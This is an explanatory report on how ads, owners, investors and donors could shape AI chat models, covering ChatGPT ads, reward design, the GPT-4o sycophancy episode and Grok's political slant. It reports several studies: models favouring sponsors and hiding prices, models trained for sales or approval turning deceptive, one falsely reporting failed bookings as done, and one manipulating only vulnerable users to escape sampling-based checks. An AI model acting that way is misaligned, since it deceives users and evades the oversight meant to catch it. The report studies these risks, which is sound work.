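OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. It limited the test to logged-in adults on the free tier and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). People on more expensive plans see no ads, and free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day. By 21 October, ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

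The ads appear below ChatGPT's answers, with a label and the advertiser's name. Someone who asks for recipes might see an ad for meal kits. According to OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company selects ads by the subject and apparent purpose of the conversation, the text of the ad, the page it links to, and hints from the advertiser about suitable conversations. If the user has left personalisation on, OpenAI also considers their wider use of ChatGPT, which can include past chats. Eligible ads then compete in a second-price auction, in which the winner pays about the minimum needed to beat the runner-up. The auction also weighs relevance, so the highest bidder does not always win. OpenAI recommends that advertisers who pay by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5.

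EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the software that places ads in ChatGPT. One language model reads the conversation and picks candidate ads, an auction tool sets the placement and price, and another model writes a neutral introduction to each ad. These models and their code are separate from the system that writes the answers, so a failure on the advertising side does not delay a reply. OpenAI gave the model that picks candidate ads its own post-training, so advertising has already shaped at least one trained model, though not one that answers questions.

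Newer formats bring ads closer to the conversation. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an ad chat with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. In October, the company said it would test image ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating a picture, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The Next Web (2026) warned that conversational ads could blur the line between commercial and ordinary content more effectively than anything Google or Meta had tried. A sponsored agent presumably works for the business that pays for it, and a user who has just been talking to ChatGPT may not distinguish between them.

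Google and Meta depend far more on advertising than OpenAI does, but they were slower to put ads inside their assistants. Goldman (2026) noted in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* that Google said in January it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. Google does sell ads around the AI-written summaries in its search engine, matching them to both the summary's text and the user's question.

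Meta uses its assistant mainly as a source of data. Since 16 December 2025, it has used people's conversations with Meta AI to help choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, except in a few places such as the European Union. A user who asks Meta AI about hiking trails may later see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, health, politics and some other sensitive subjects to target ads. Its announcement included no promise comparable to OpenAI's about the assistant's answers.

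### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Before its first test of ads, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not influence answers and that it would optimise answers for what is most helpful to the user. It also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and said that it put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

The promise about time matters most for training, because a developer could keep ads out of the answers and still train the model to prolong conversations. The February announcement repeated the promise about answers, but under the same heading, "Long-term value", it discussed making ads more relevant and did not mention time spent. The February post says it is putting the earlier principles into practice, so this omission is not a retraction.

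According to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026), OpenAI's Asad Awan told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model" of ChatGPT. This is narrower than the company's promise about answers, because if OpenAI used a system prompt to tell ChatGPT to recommend a sponsor, the answers would change without any change to the model's weights.

OpenAI needs people to believe its promise, because users who suspected ChatGPT of working for advertisers would trust its recommendations less, and the ads beside them would lose value. On 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion and more than a billion weekly ChatGPT users. That is roughly a dollar a year per user, while a Go subscriber in the United States pays $96. At those rates, the company would lose far more from one cancelled subscription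 than it could gain from inserting a few sponsors into that person's answers. But OpenAI has a growing reason to test how much influence users will tolerate. The forecasting firm eMarketer, cited by Axios, expects AI search to grow from 0.7% of American search advertising to 13.6% in 2029.

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would carry no ads. *Claude is a space to think* says the company wants Claude to "act unambiguously in our users' interests". It notes that people discuss private matters with Claude, and gives the example of a user who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without advertisers would look into the possible causes, but one that depended on advertising would also have a reason to try to sell the user something. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would encourage a company to maximise how long people spend with its assistant and how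 often they return, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. The company did not rule out changing its mind, and promised to explain its reasons if it did.

Anthropic's position also suits its business. It earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, and Constellation Research saw the announcement as a sign that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, was concentrating on business users. A company with a smaller free audience gives up less revenue by refusing ads. Anthropic also used the refusal in its marketing, running Super Bowl commercials that mocked the idea of a chatbot interrupting personal advice with a sales pitch.

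OpenAI and Anthropic largely agree that letting ads affect training goals is dangerous. OpenAI says it can sell ads without letting this happen, but Anthropic doubts that a company would keep to this for long. The published promises describe intentions, so they can't be used to determine which company is right.

### How advertising could change an answer

A developer could put a sponsored instruction in the system prompt, such as a request to recommend one airline when a user asks about flights. The instruction would change the model's answers but not the values trained into it.

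A developer could instead include revenue in the reward during reinforcement learning. The model would then learn to prefer answers that make money, and would keep this preference even on plans without ads. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* asks how users could trust such a model to put accuracy before profit.

The reward could also count engagement, for example whether the user sends another message or comes back the next day. Longer conversations leave more room for ads, so this reward could serve advertisers just as well, even if nobody mentioned advertising to the people who train the model. This would be the hardest influence to trace, because a developer could truthfully say that no advertiser had any part in training.

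#### A worked example

Suppose a user asks Tern, the invented chat model, how to stop a kitchen tap from dripping. One possible answer explains how to replace a worn washer. Another says little about the washer and recommends a plumbing company that pays for referrals. The developer scores both answers for how much they help the user and how much revenue they bring in, and combines the scores:

reward = user benefit + k × revenue

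The number k is the weight the developer gives to revenue. The answer about the washer scores 0.9 for benefit and 0 for revenue, so its reward is 0.9 for any k. The answer about the plumber scores 0.7 for benefit and 0.5 for revenue, so its reward is 0.7 + 0.5k.

| k | Reward for the washer answer | Reward for the plumber answer | Answer that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Washer |
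| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Washer |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Neither |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Plumber |

The plumber wins once k exceeds 0.4, which is the benefit the user loses (0.2) divided by the revenue the developer gains (0.5).

A much smaller k can still matter when two answers are almost equally good. Suppose the user needs a plumber, and Tern can recommend an independent one with a benefit of 0.80 or the sponsor with a benefit of 0.79. If the sponsor again brings in 0.5 of revenue, Tern will recommend it whenever k exceeds 0.02. With k at 0.1, Tern would still explain the washer repair to anyone who could fix the tap alone, but would send nearly everyone else to the sponsor. A tester who tried only obvious conflicts of interest would conclude that Tern was honest. Brin and Page predicted the same kind of subtle bias in search engines.

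The same arithmetic applies to engagement. Suppose the full explanation of the washer has a 0.1 chance of getting a reply, because the user will probably leave to fix the tap. An answer that gives only the first step and offers to continue scores 0.8 for benefit but has a 0.6 chance of a reply. If the developer rewards replies instead of revenue, the incomplete answer scores higher overall when the weight on replies exceeds 0.2.

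Real developers can only estimate benefit from ratings, tests and the judgments of other models, and an answer that pleases the user may score well without helping. Revenue can also influence training without appearing in any formula. If a company tries two versions of a model on the public and releases the one that earns more, it has selected for revenue even though each version was trained on benefit alone. EconoTimes describes separate code for ads and answers at OpenAI, but that separation would not prevent this kind of selection.

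### Models told to favour a sponsor

Most recent experiments on sponsored recommendations instruct existing models rather than train them. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) told models that they worked for a company with sponsors, then put them in conversations where the sponsor's interest conflicted with the user's. In one test, where the model helped a customer choose between flights, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time, although it cost almost twice as much.

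In another test, the user had already decided what to buy, but GPT-5.1 still brought up the sponsor 94% of the time. Some models also hid information. Qwen 3 Next, for example, concealed prices in 24% of the comparisons that made the sponsor look bad. Most of the models put the company's interest ahead of the user's in many of these situations. Their behaviour varied with how much they reasoned before answering and how wealthy the user seemed.

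*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reran the four experiments on twelve models and found that the preference for sponsors disappeared in every model when the user added a request of about thirty tokens. This kind of user education does not help against harmful sponsored products, however. The rerun came within four percentage points of the earlier study's central estimate for GPT-3.5. It also uncovered three implementation errors that the original paper's description was not detailed enough to prevent, so the exact percentages may depend on choices that few readers would notice.

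If one sentence from the user can cancel the effect, the preference for the sponsor probably came from the instruction and not from the weights. Training still affects the results, because developers teach models to follow instructions from the businesses that build on them, and also teach them when to put the user first. When one model recommends the expensive flight and another objects, despite the same instruction from the same sponsor, the difference comes from how their developers trained them. An advertiser could therefore benefit from obedience that the developer trained into the model for ordinary business customers.

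Users may not notice advertising in a chatbot's answers. In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot that worked personalised product mentions into its answers on 179 people. The participants had trouble spotting the ads, and even preferred the answers that contained hidden ones. A developer that trained on ratings from such users could unintentionally reward concealed advertising. The researchers also fine-tuned an open model, Phi-4-Ads, to serve ads. This shows that a developer could build advertising into a model's weights, though no major developer is known to have done so.

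### Models trained to sell and to please

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience and measured whether the models became less honest. Each model wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Another language model played customers, voters and readers with different backgrounds, and chose between competing messages.

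One method trained the model to imitate the messages the audience preferred. A second method also trained it to predict what audience members thought of each message. The researchers then compared the trained models with the originals and used another model to check the messages for false or harmful content.

| Task | Gain with the audience | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
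| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These are relative increases, so the largest figure does not mean that most posts were false. A rate that rises from 2% to almost 6% has grown by nearly 189%.

The models were instructed to stay truthful and keep to the material they were given, but the trained models broke these instructions more often than the untrained ones. In one example, a trained model claimed that a product was made of silicone, which the description did not support. Some false claims persuaded the simulated customers, and training made such claims more common even though nobody had rewarded falsehood as such.

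This study is the closest experimental match to a reward that includes revenue. But its reward depends entirely on the audience's choice and gives no weight to user benefit. A commercial developer would also reward accuracy and penalise deception, which might prevent most of the effect. The customers were simulated, and a model that learns to persuade another model may be exploiting weaknesses that people don't share. The study therefore shows that training for sales can produce deception, but not how much a realistic mixture of rewards would produce.

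An earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), trained small open-weight models for approval instead of sales, using ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a sympathetic listener and learned to encourage bad habits because some users rated it highly for doing so. In another, the model had to book tickets through a system that sometimes failed, and it learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through.

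The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users easy to manipulate. The model learned to recognise and manipulate these users, while behaving well with nearly everyone else. An average over all users would hide this behaviour from anyone looking for it by sampling ordinary conversations. Adding safety examples to the training, or using another model to remove bad conversations from the data, helped in some cases, but in others the model switched to subtler manipulation. Standard tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them against the evidence, did not reliably reveal the problem.

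Williams and colleagues rewarded their model with a rating of the kind any developer might collect to improve its product, and their study did not include an advertiser.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened in a commercial product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

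OpenAI described the cause in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

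OpenAI's checks before release gave conflicting results. Its automatic tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that decided whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that people in the trial were also more likely to come back to the new version daily. If so, a measure of engagement helped the update to pass, whether or not engagement was part of the reward.

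OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which reduced the flattery, and then restored the earlier model. The rollback suggests that the flattery was at least partly in the weights and that instructions could not fully remove it.

The episode shows that signals of user approval can change the manner of a model that hundreds of millions of people use, and that the developer can miss the change until the public complains. It is not evidence of a funder's influence, because it happened more than nine months before advertising appeared in ChatGPT, and no advertiser asked or paid for a more flattering model.

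### Subscriptions reward engagement too

The same episode supports the main reply to Anthropic's argument, which is that a company doesn't need ads to want people's attention, because subscribers who stop using a product cancel it. In *What We're Optimizing ChatGPT For* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came to do. But it added that it also looked at whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, since this showed that ChatGPT was useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, before ChatGPT had any ads, its head told staff that the company aimed to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

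Anthropic has similar incentives. It wants subscribers to renew, and businesses that build on Claude pay for the amount of text the model reads and writes, so Anthropic earns more from longer answers. Its reasons for refusing ads are also reasons to examine what any developer, including Anthropic, rewards in training.

Subscriptions and ads still reward somewhat different behaviour. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee for ten messages as for a thousand, and the developer pays for the computing power each message uses. The most profitable subscriber therefore asks an occasional important question, gets a good answer and keeps paying. With ads, each additional message can bring in more money, especially if it concerns something the user might buy. Training for subscriptions could therefore make a model more flattering in general, while training for ad revenue would also reward it for turning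 conversations toward shopping. For example, the model might tell someone who mentions back pain less about exercises and more about chairs.

Researchers can look for this difference. If newer versions of ChatGPT were more agreeable than older ones but did not mention products more often, competition for users would explain the change at least as well as advertising would.

### What outsiders could test

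As of early December 2026, no public evidence appears to show that an advertiser has affected the training data, refusals or fine-tuning of a major developer's model. The experiments show that models will follow a sponsor's instructions and that training for sales or approval can make them deceptive, but not that a developer has trained a public model for its advertisers. OpenAI's account of separate systems is evidence against such training, but it comes from the company itself, and outsiders cannot inspect the reward it uses.

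Free users of ChatGPT see ads and Plus subscribers do not, so researchers could ask both versions for recommendations on the same day, in product categories where some companies advertise and their competitors don't. If both tiers ran the same model and only the free version favoured the advertisers, the likely cause would be an instruction or another part of the software. Researchers could also compare countries where ads arrived early with those where they arrived late.

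Neither comparison would detect a preference in the weights, because it would affect every tier and country that used the model. To detect one, researchers would have to compare models that OpenAI trained before February 2026 with later ones, preferably through its API, where they can leave out ChatGPT's system prompt. They could then check whether companies that started to advertise had gained more recommendations than similar companies that had not. Even a clear gain might have another cause, since companies that buy ads also tend to publish more about their products, and a newer model may have learned about them from the web.

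Advertisers could affect refusals for a different reason, which is that many of them do not want their names near conversations about suicide, war or sex. On other platforms, this has given companies a motive to discourage such material. So far, OpenAI has dealt with the problem by withholding ads, which leaves ChatGPT free to discuss these subjects. Its rules for the American test kept ads away from health, mental health and politics, and some advertisers can now list phrases they want to avoid. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI is also developing trials with DoubleVerify and IAS, two firms that check whether ads appear in suitable places.

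They also mean such conversations earn no ad revenue. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that OpenAI had brought in two advertising firms to help sell unfilled ad space. A developer under pressure to fill more of its space could relax its rules on where ads may appear, or train its model to steer conversations away from subjects that advertisers avoid. Users would notice an ad beside a conversation about depression, but they might mistake a model's new reluctance to discuss depression for caution.

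## Owners, investors and donors

Unlike an advertiser, an owner can order a change to a model. Elon Musk controls xAI, which makes the chat model Grok and became part of his rocket company SpaceX in early 2026. He also controls the social network X, where Grok replies to users in public. Musk complains openly about particular answers and promises to fix them, so outsiders can compare what he asked for with Grok's later answers.

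### Grok's instructions in 2025

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), he said that xAI removed the instruction once people pointed it out and that "Elon was not involved at any point".

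On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of attacks on white farmers. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, the company then published the prompts and introduced a review process for changes to them.

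Both changes were in the system prompt, and both suited Musk, who had made similar claims about South Africa. The explanations come only from xAI, but if they are true, employees acted without his approval, perhaps hoping to please him. An owner with well-known opinions may therefore influence a system without giving orders.

xAI made the next change officially, telling Grok over the 4 July weekend to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, noted that the new prompt also instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler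 and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI apologised and gave a technical cause. For 16 hours, old code had made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones. The fault was "independent of the underlying language model", according to the statement in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). By this account, the problem lay in the text that the software retrieved and passed to the model. But xAI also temporarily withdrew the instruction about political incorrectness, so it apparently suspected the prompt too.

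On 12 July Musk blamed the model's training, writing that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes for Grok’s antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. He promised that the next foundation model would be much better because xAI was choosing its training data more selectively. This is unusually direct evidence that an owner wanted to change a model's weights because instructions had not given him the answers he wanted, though it is evidence only of his intent.

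### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

Grok 4, released on 9 July 2025, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. When one user asked for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine, it searched his posts on X first. Asked about New York's mayoral election, it looked at polls and then Musk's posts, and said that one candidate's proposal for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision". These examples come from an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. In most of AFP's own tests, Grok did not cite Musk.

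Grok had no known instruction to search for Musk's views, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025). Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions but, knowing that xAI had made it, searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company".

Musk's opinions entered Grok's answers through search, but the tendency to look for them probably came from training. xAI responded as though it had, adding an instruction not to rely on the public statements of Grok's developers and noting that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". The behaviour could have arisen without anyone at xAI intending it, because a model that has learned who owns it and can search for the owner's views may defer to them without being told to.

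### How far the answers moved in 2025

The New York Times measured how xAI's system prompts affected Grok's answers to 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters put the questions to Grok through its programming interface (API), adding system prompts that xAI had used on different dates so that they could compare the effects directly.

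One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May prompt, Grok declined to answer. In June, after Grok told a user on X that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. With the 6 July prompt, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). On 15 July, xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

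The newspaper also tested a version of Grok without these instructions, which xAI sold to businesses. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. So most of the slant that users of X saw that summer came from the prompt. The newspaper's method of applying old prompts to one model shows what the prompts do, but it would not detect any change xAI made to the weights between May and July.

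Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* instead gives fine-tuning as the most likely explanation for Grok's move to the right. As an example, it describes how Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to fix the answer "in the morning", and the next day's version named low birth rates. A change that fast is more consistent with a new prompt than with new training, as are the Times's results.

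Musk changed some of Grok's conspicuous answers without making the model conservative overall. In Brookings' tests, Grok had moved right on the Political Compass, a 62-question quiz, but a 16-question Pew quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". *AI's Political Architecture*, by freesystems, reported that in the same period, Americans who read models' answers to contentious questions judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models.

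At two smaller companies, training a chatbot affected its political leaning much more than choosing its sources did. Gab, a conservative social network, built a chatbot called Arya that scored far right on both quizzes, which Brookings attributes to fine-tuning. Arya also gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of the questions and often garbled its words. Truth Social, Trump's social network, offers a search chatbot that runs on Perplexity's technology. The chatbot cited only a handful of outlets, mostly conservative, yet its answers scored as liberal on both quizzes.

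### Grok in 2026

Newer versions of Grok lean right more consistently. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), a role-play test of eight models, Grok leaned right and the other seven leaned left. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Among the answers it judged biased, Grok's leaned right and the other chatbots' leaned left, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

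The widest gap comes from an October 2026 test by Convovo, a research and design studio. It asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, with web search on, to name one candidate in each of 479 American elections, three times per race. When the models chose a major-party candidate, Grok chose the Republican 91.7% of the time and GPT chose the Democrat 97.4% of the time. Grok refused 375 of its 1,437 requests, so it chose the Republican in about 66% of all requests. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the full counts.

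Convovo's results do not show that the preference comes from Grok's weights. With search off and the candidates' names and parties supplied, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. With search on, Grok found a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and posts on X in 41%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Search results may therefore account for much of the preference, although training could affect what Grok searches for and which results it relies on. Because Musk owns X, he could also influence Grok's answers by changing which posts X shows it, without changing the model.

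Each request to Grok also contained about 1,240 tokens that the researchers had not written and could not read. These could be harmless instructions for using the search tool, but they mean that a test of Grok through the API may still include a system prompt. OpenAI objected that the API does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT, and both companies' consumer apps refused to answer the question.

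*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared the answers two versions of Grok gave about abortion. Scripted users revealed their politics in small talk, asked whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Another model scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), leaving out refusals.

| User | Grok 3, tested in February 2026 | Grok 4.3, tested in July 2026 |
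|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 9.2 | 3.9 to 4.7 |
| Moderately conservative | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Strongly conservative | 0 (only two answers) | 0.8 |

Grok 3 agreed with both sides, but Grok 4.3 agreed only with conservatives and answered them more often than Grok 3 had. Moderate conservatives got less restrictive answers than before, however, so the change was not uniformly to the right. Both versions refused so often that the average changed little, from 5.10 to 4.72, when refusals were counted as neutral.

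The two versions are different models, so training is a more likely cause here than it was in July 2025. But Timoneda says outsiders cannot tell whether xAI intended the change or caused it by accident while training for something else. A hidden prompt could also have contributed.

Grok's lean also depends on the subject and the country. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues gave six models 24,717 writing tasks each before the Swedish election. Grok 4.3 differed most from the others on migration, crime and gender. Overall, though, its answers were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, as were those of the other five models, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant.

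Musk also spends money on elections, so Grok's treatment of politicians is a more specific test of whether it serves his interests. In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. For nine in ten Republicans, but only about half the Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. The politicians' own ideology explained this difference, because Grokipedia's biographies leaned further left than Wikipedia's for the most liberal politicians and further right for the most conservative.

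Grokipedia's articles on Republicans showed no extra bias in races where Musk's political fund, America PAC, had spent money. If Musk's opinions have influenced Grokipedia, they seem to have shaped its general outlook rather than made it favour the candidates he paid to support. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) found such an outlook in articles on members of governments, which were most favourable to politicians on the economic right and less favourable to social liberals.

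### Is Grok correcting a bias?

xAI's answer to its critics is that rival models are biased and Grok is not. When it introduced Grok 4.20 in early 2026, a spokesperson said that the model was "engineered to pursue maximum truth" and that other major models had been "lobotomized by the woke mind virus". Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, describes the examples that Musk and others posted. Asked whether America is on stolen land, Grok said no, ChatGPT and Claude said yes, and Gemini called the matter complex. Asked whether Trump was right to authorise a strike on Iran, Grok said yes and ChatGPT said no, while Claude and Gemini declined to choose.

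The complaint that rival models lean left has good support. One model chose Democrats 97% of the time when forced to choose. In the study by Westwood and colleagues, readers from both parties saw most models as leaning left, and Brookings found that the mainstream chatbots still leaned left after Trump returned to office.

Grok's answers are still not neutral. "Yes" and "no" are equally partisan answers to whether a president was right to start a war, and the models that declined to choose were closer to neutral. xAI once took a similar view. The system prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) let Grok 4 ignore a user's demand for a set format when answering a subjective political question.

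The claim that Grok is more truthful has less support. Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 52% of Grok's answers about elections, compared with nearly 36% across all four chatbots. In Timoneda's experiment, Grok scored 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus on climate change when given no information about the user, but 6.78 with strong sceptics. Between a fifth and a third of its answers to sceptics described the warming as mostly natural and the threat as exaggerated. Four of the other five models scored at least 9.8 with the same users.

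In a speech on 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance accused AI developers of pushing their politics on users. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, replied that Musk is the one who has been caught doing this. Musk is indeed the best-documented case of an owner's influence, but he announces his intentions to millions of people, and a quieter owner would leave much less evidence. Web text is enough to explain why his rivals' models lean left, until someone shows that their owners asked for it.

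### Investors without daily control

Cloud companies are among the largest investors in Grok's rivals. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company and had rights to use its models until 2032. OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic, according to court filings from early 2025, but had no voting rights, board seat or board observer rights. Amazon had by then invested $8 billion in Anthropic and also supplied much of its computing power.

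Microsoft's licence lets it adapt OpenAI's models for its own products without OpenAI having to change ChatGPT. In March 2025, Britain's competition regulator concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control the company.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have structures meant to limit investors' influence. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. Under commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI's directors must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' returns when they decide questions of safety and security. Anthropic relies on its trust and on non-voting shares.

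Investors can still apply pressure in other ways. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days. Microsoft had helped decide who ran the company, but it had not decided how the company's models would respond to users.

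Sovereign wealth funds, which invest money for states, have also bought stakes in the leading developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs both MGX and G42, the company behind the Arabic model Jais. Qatar's fund has invested in xAI and Anthropic, and Singapore's GIC helped lead Anthropic's funding round of February 2026.

In a message to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's Amodei said he wanted Gulf money without giving the investors any formal power, but acknowledged that the hope of further investment could give them influence anyway and make later requests harder to resist. He was thinking mainly of pressure to build data centres in the region. A fund could use the same influence to ask that the company's AI give gentler answers about the fund's government.

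There is no well-known case of a cloud company or sovereign fund using its stake to change how a developer's public model behaves. This is some evidence against crude interference, because users noticed Grok's odd answers about South Africa within hours and would probably notice if ChatGPT kept praising Abu Dhabi. It is little evidence against subtler influence, because investment contracts are mostly private and a developer may avoid offending an investor without being asked. The tests of Grok and its rivals covered American parties, abortion and Swedish policy, so they would not have detected a bias in favor of Amazon's products or in answers about Qatar's treatment of migrant workers.

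Researchers could look for such a bias by asking models about an investor's home country before and after the investor bought its stake. Because MGX has invested in three competing developers, the comparison would also need to include a developer in which the fund has no stake, such as Google.

### Grants, advisers and election safeguards

In *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, an article for the conservative news site the Daily Signal, Lucas (2026) noted that Anthropic consults three outside groups about its election safeguards, and that foundations that support left-leaning causes have given money to two of them. Lucas implied that the donors' politics could influence Claude through the groups' advice.

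The Omidyar Network and the Ford Foundation both donate to the Collective Intelligence Project and own shares in Anthropic. Ford bought $5 million worth in March 2024, about 1% of the roughly $500 million that a company tied to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, spent on Anthropic shares that month. The Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, received $976,000 from Coefficient Giving, whose main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, is a major Democratic donor and an early investor in Anthropic.

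The same article contains evidence that the groups' funding does not come only from the left. The Foundation for American Innovation also received more than $300,000 a year from each of two conservative foundations, and it says no funder provides more than 10% of its revenue. The third group, the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, has received grants from libertarian and free-market organisations.

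| Link in the claimed chain | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Foundations gave money to the groups | Good, with donors on both the left and the right |
| The groups advised Anthropic | Good, though the content of their advice is not public |
| Donors influenced the advice | None, and one group denies it |
| The advice changed Claude's rules or training | None |
| Claude's political answers changed as a result | None |

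Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally, works with experts whose funding spans the political spectrum, and tests for bias before every launch. Those tests could reveal bias in Claude but could not show whether one of those experts caused it.

One adviser's published work would, if anything, push Claude the other way. In 2024, the Future of Free Speech reported that chatbots were more likely to refuse requests for right-of-centre content than for left-of-centre. A developer acting on this finding would train its model to refuse fewer requests for right-of-centre content.

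Even clear evidence that Claude leans left would not by itself support the allegation, because ChatGPT and Gemini lean the same way. Linking a slant to the advisers would require their written advice, a later matching change in Anthropic's guidelines or training examples, and a shift in Claude's answers about elections that did not appear in the answers of other companies' models.
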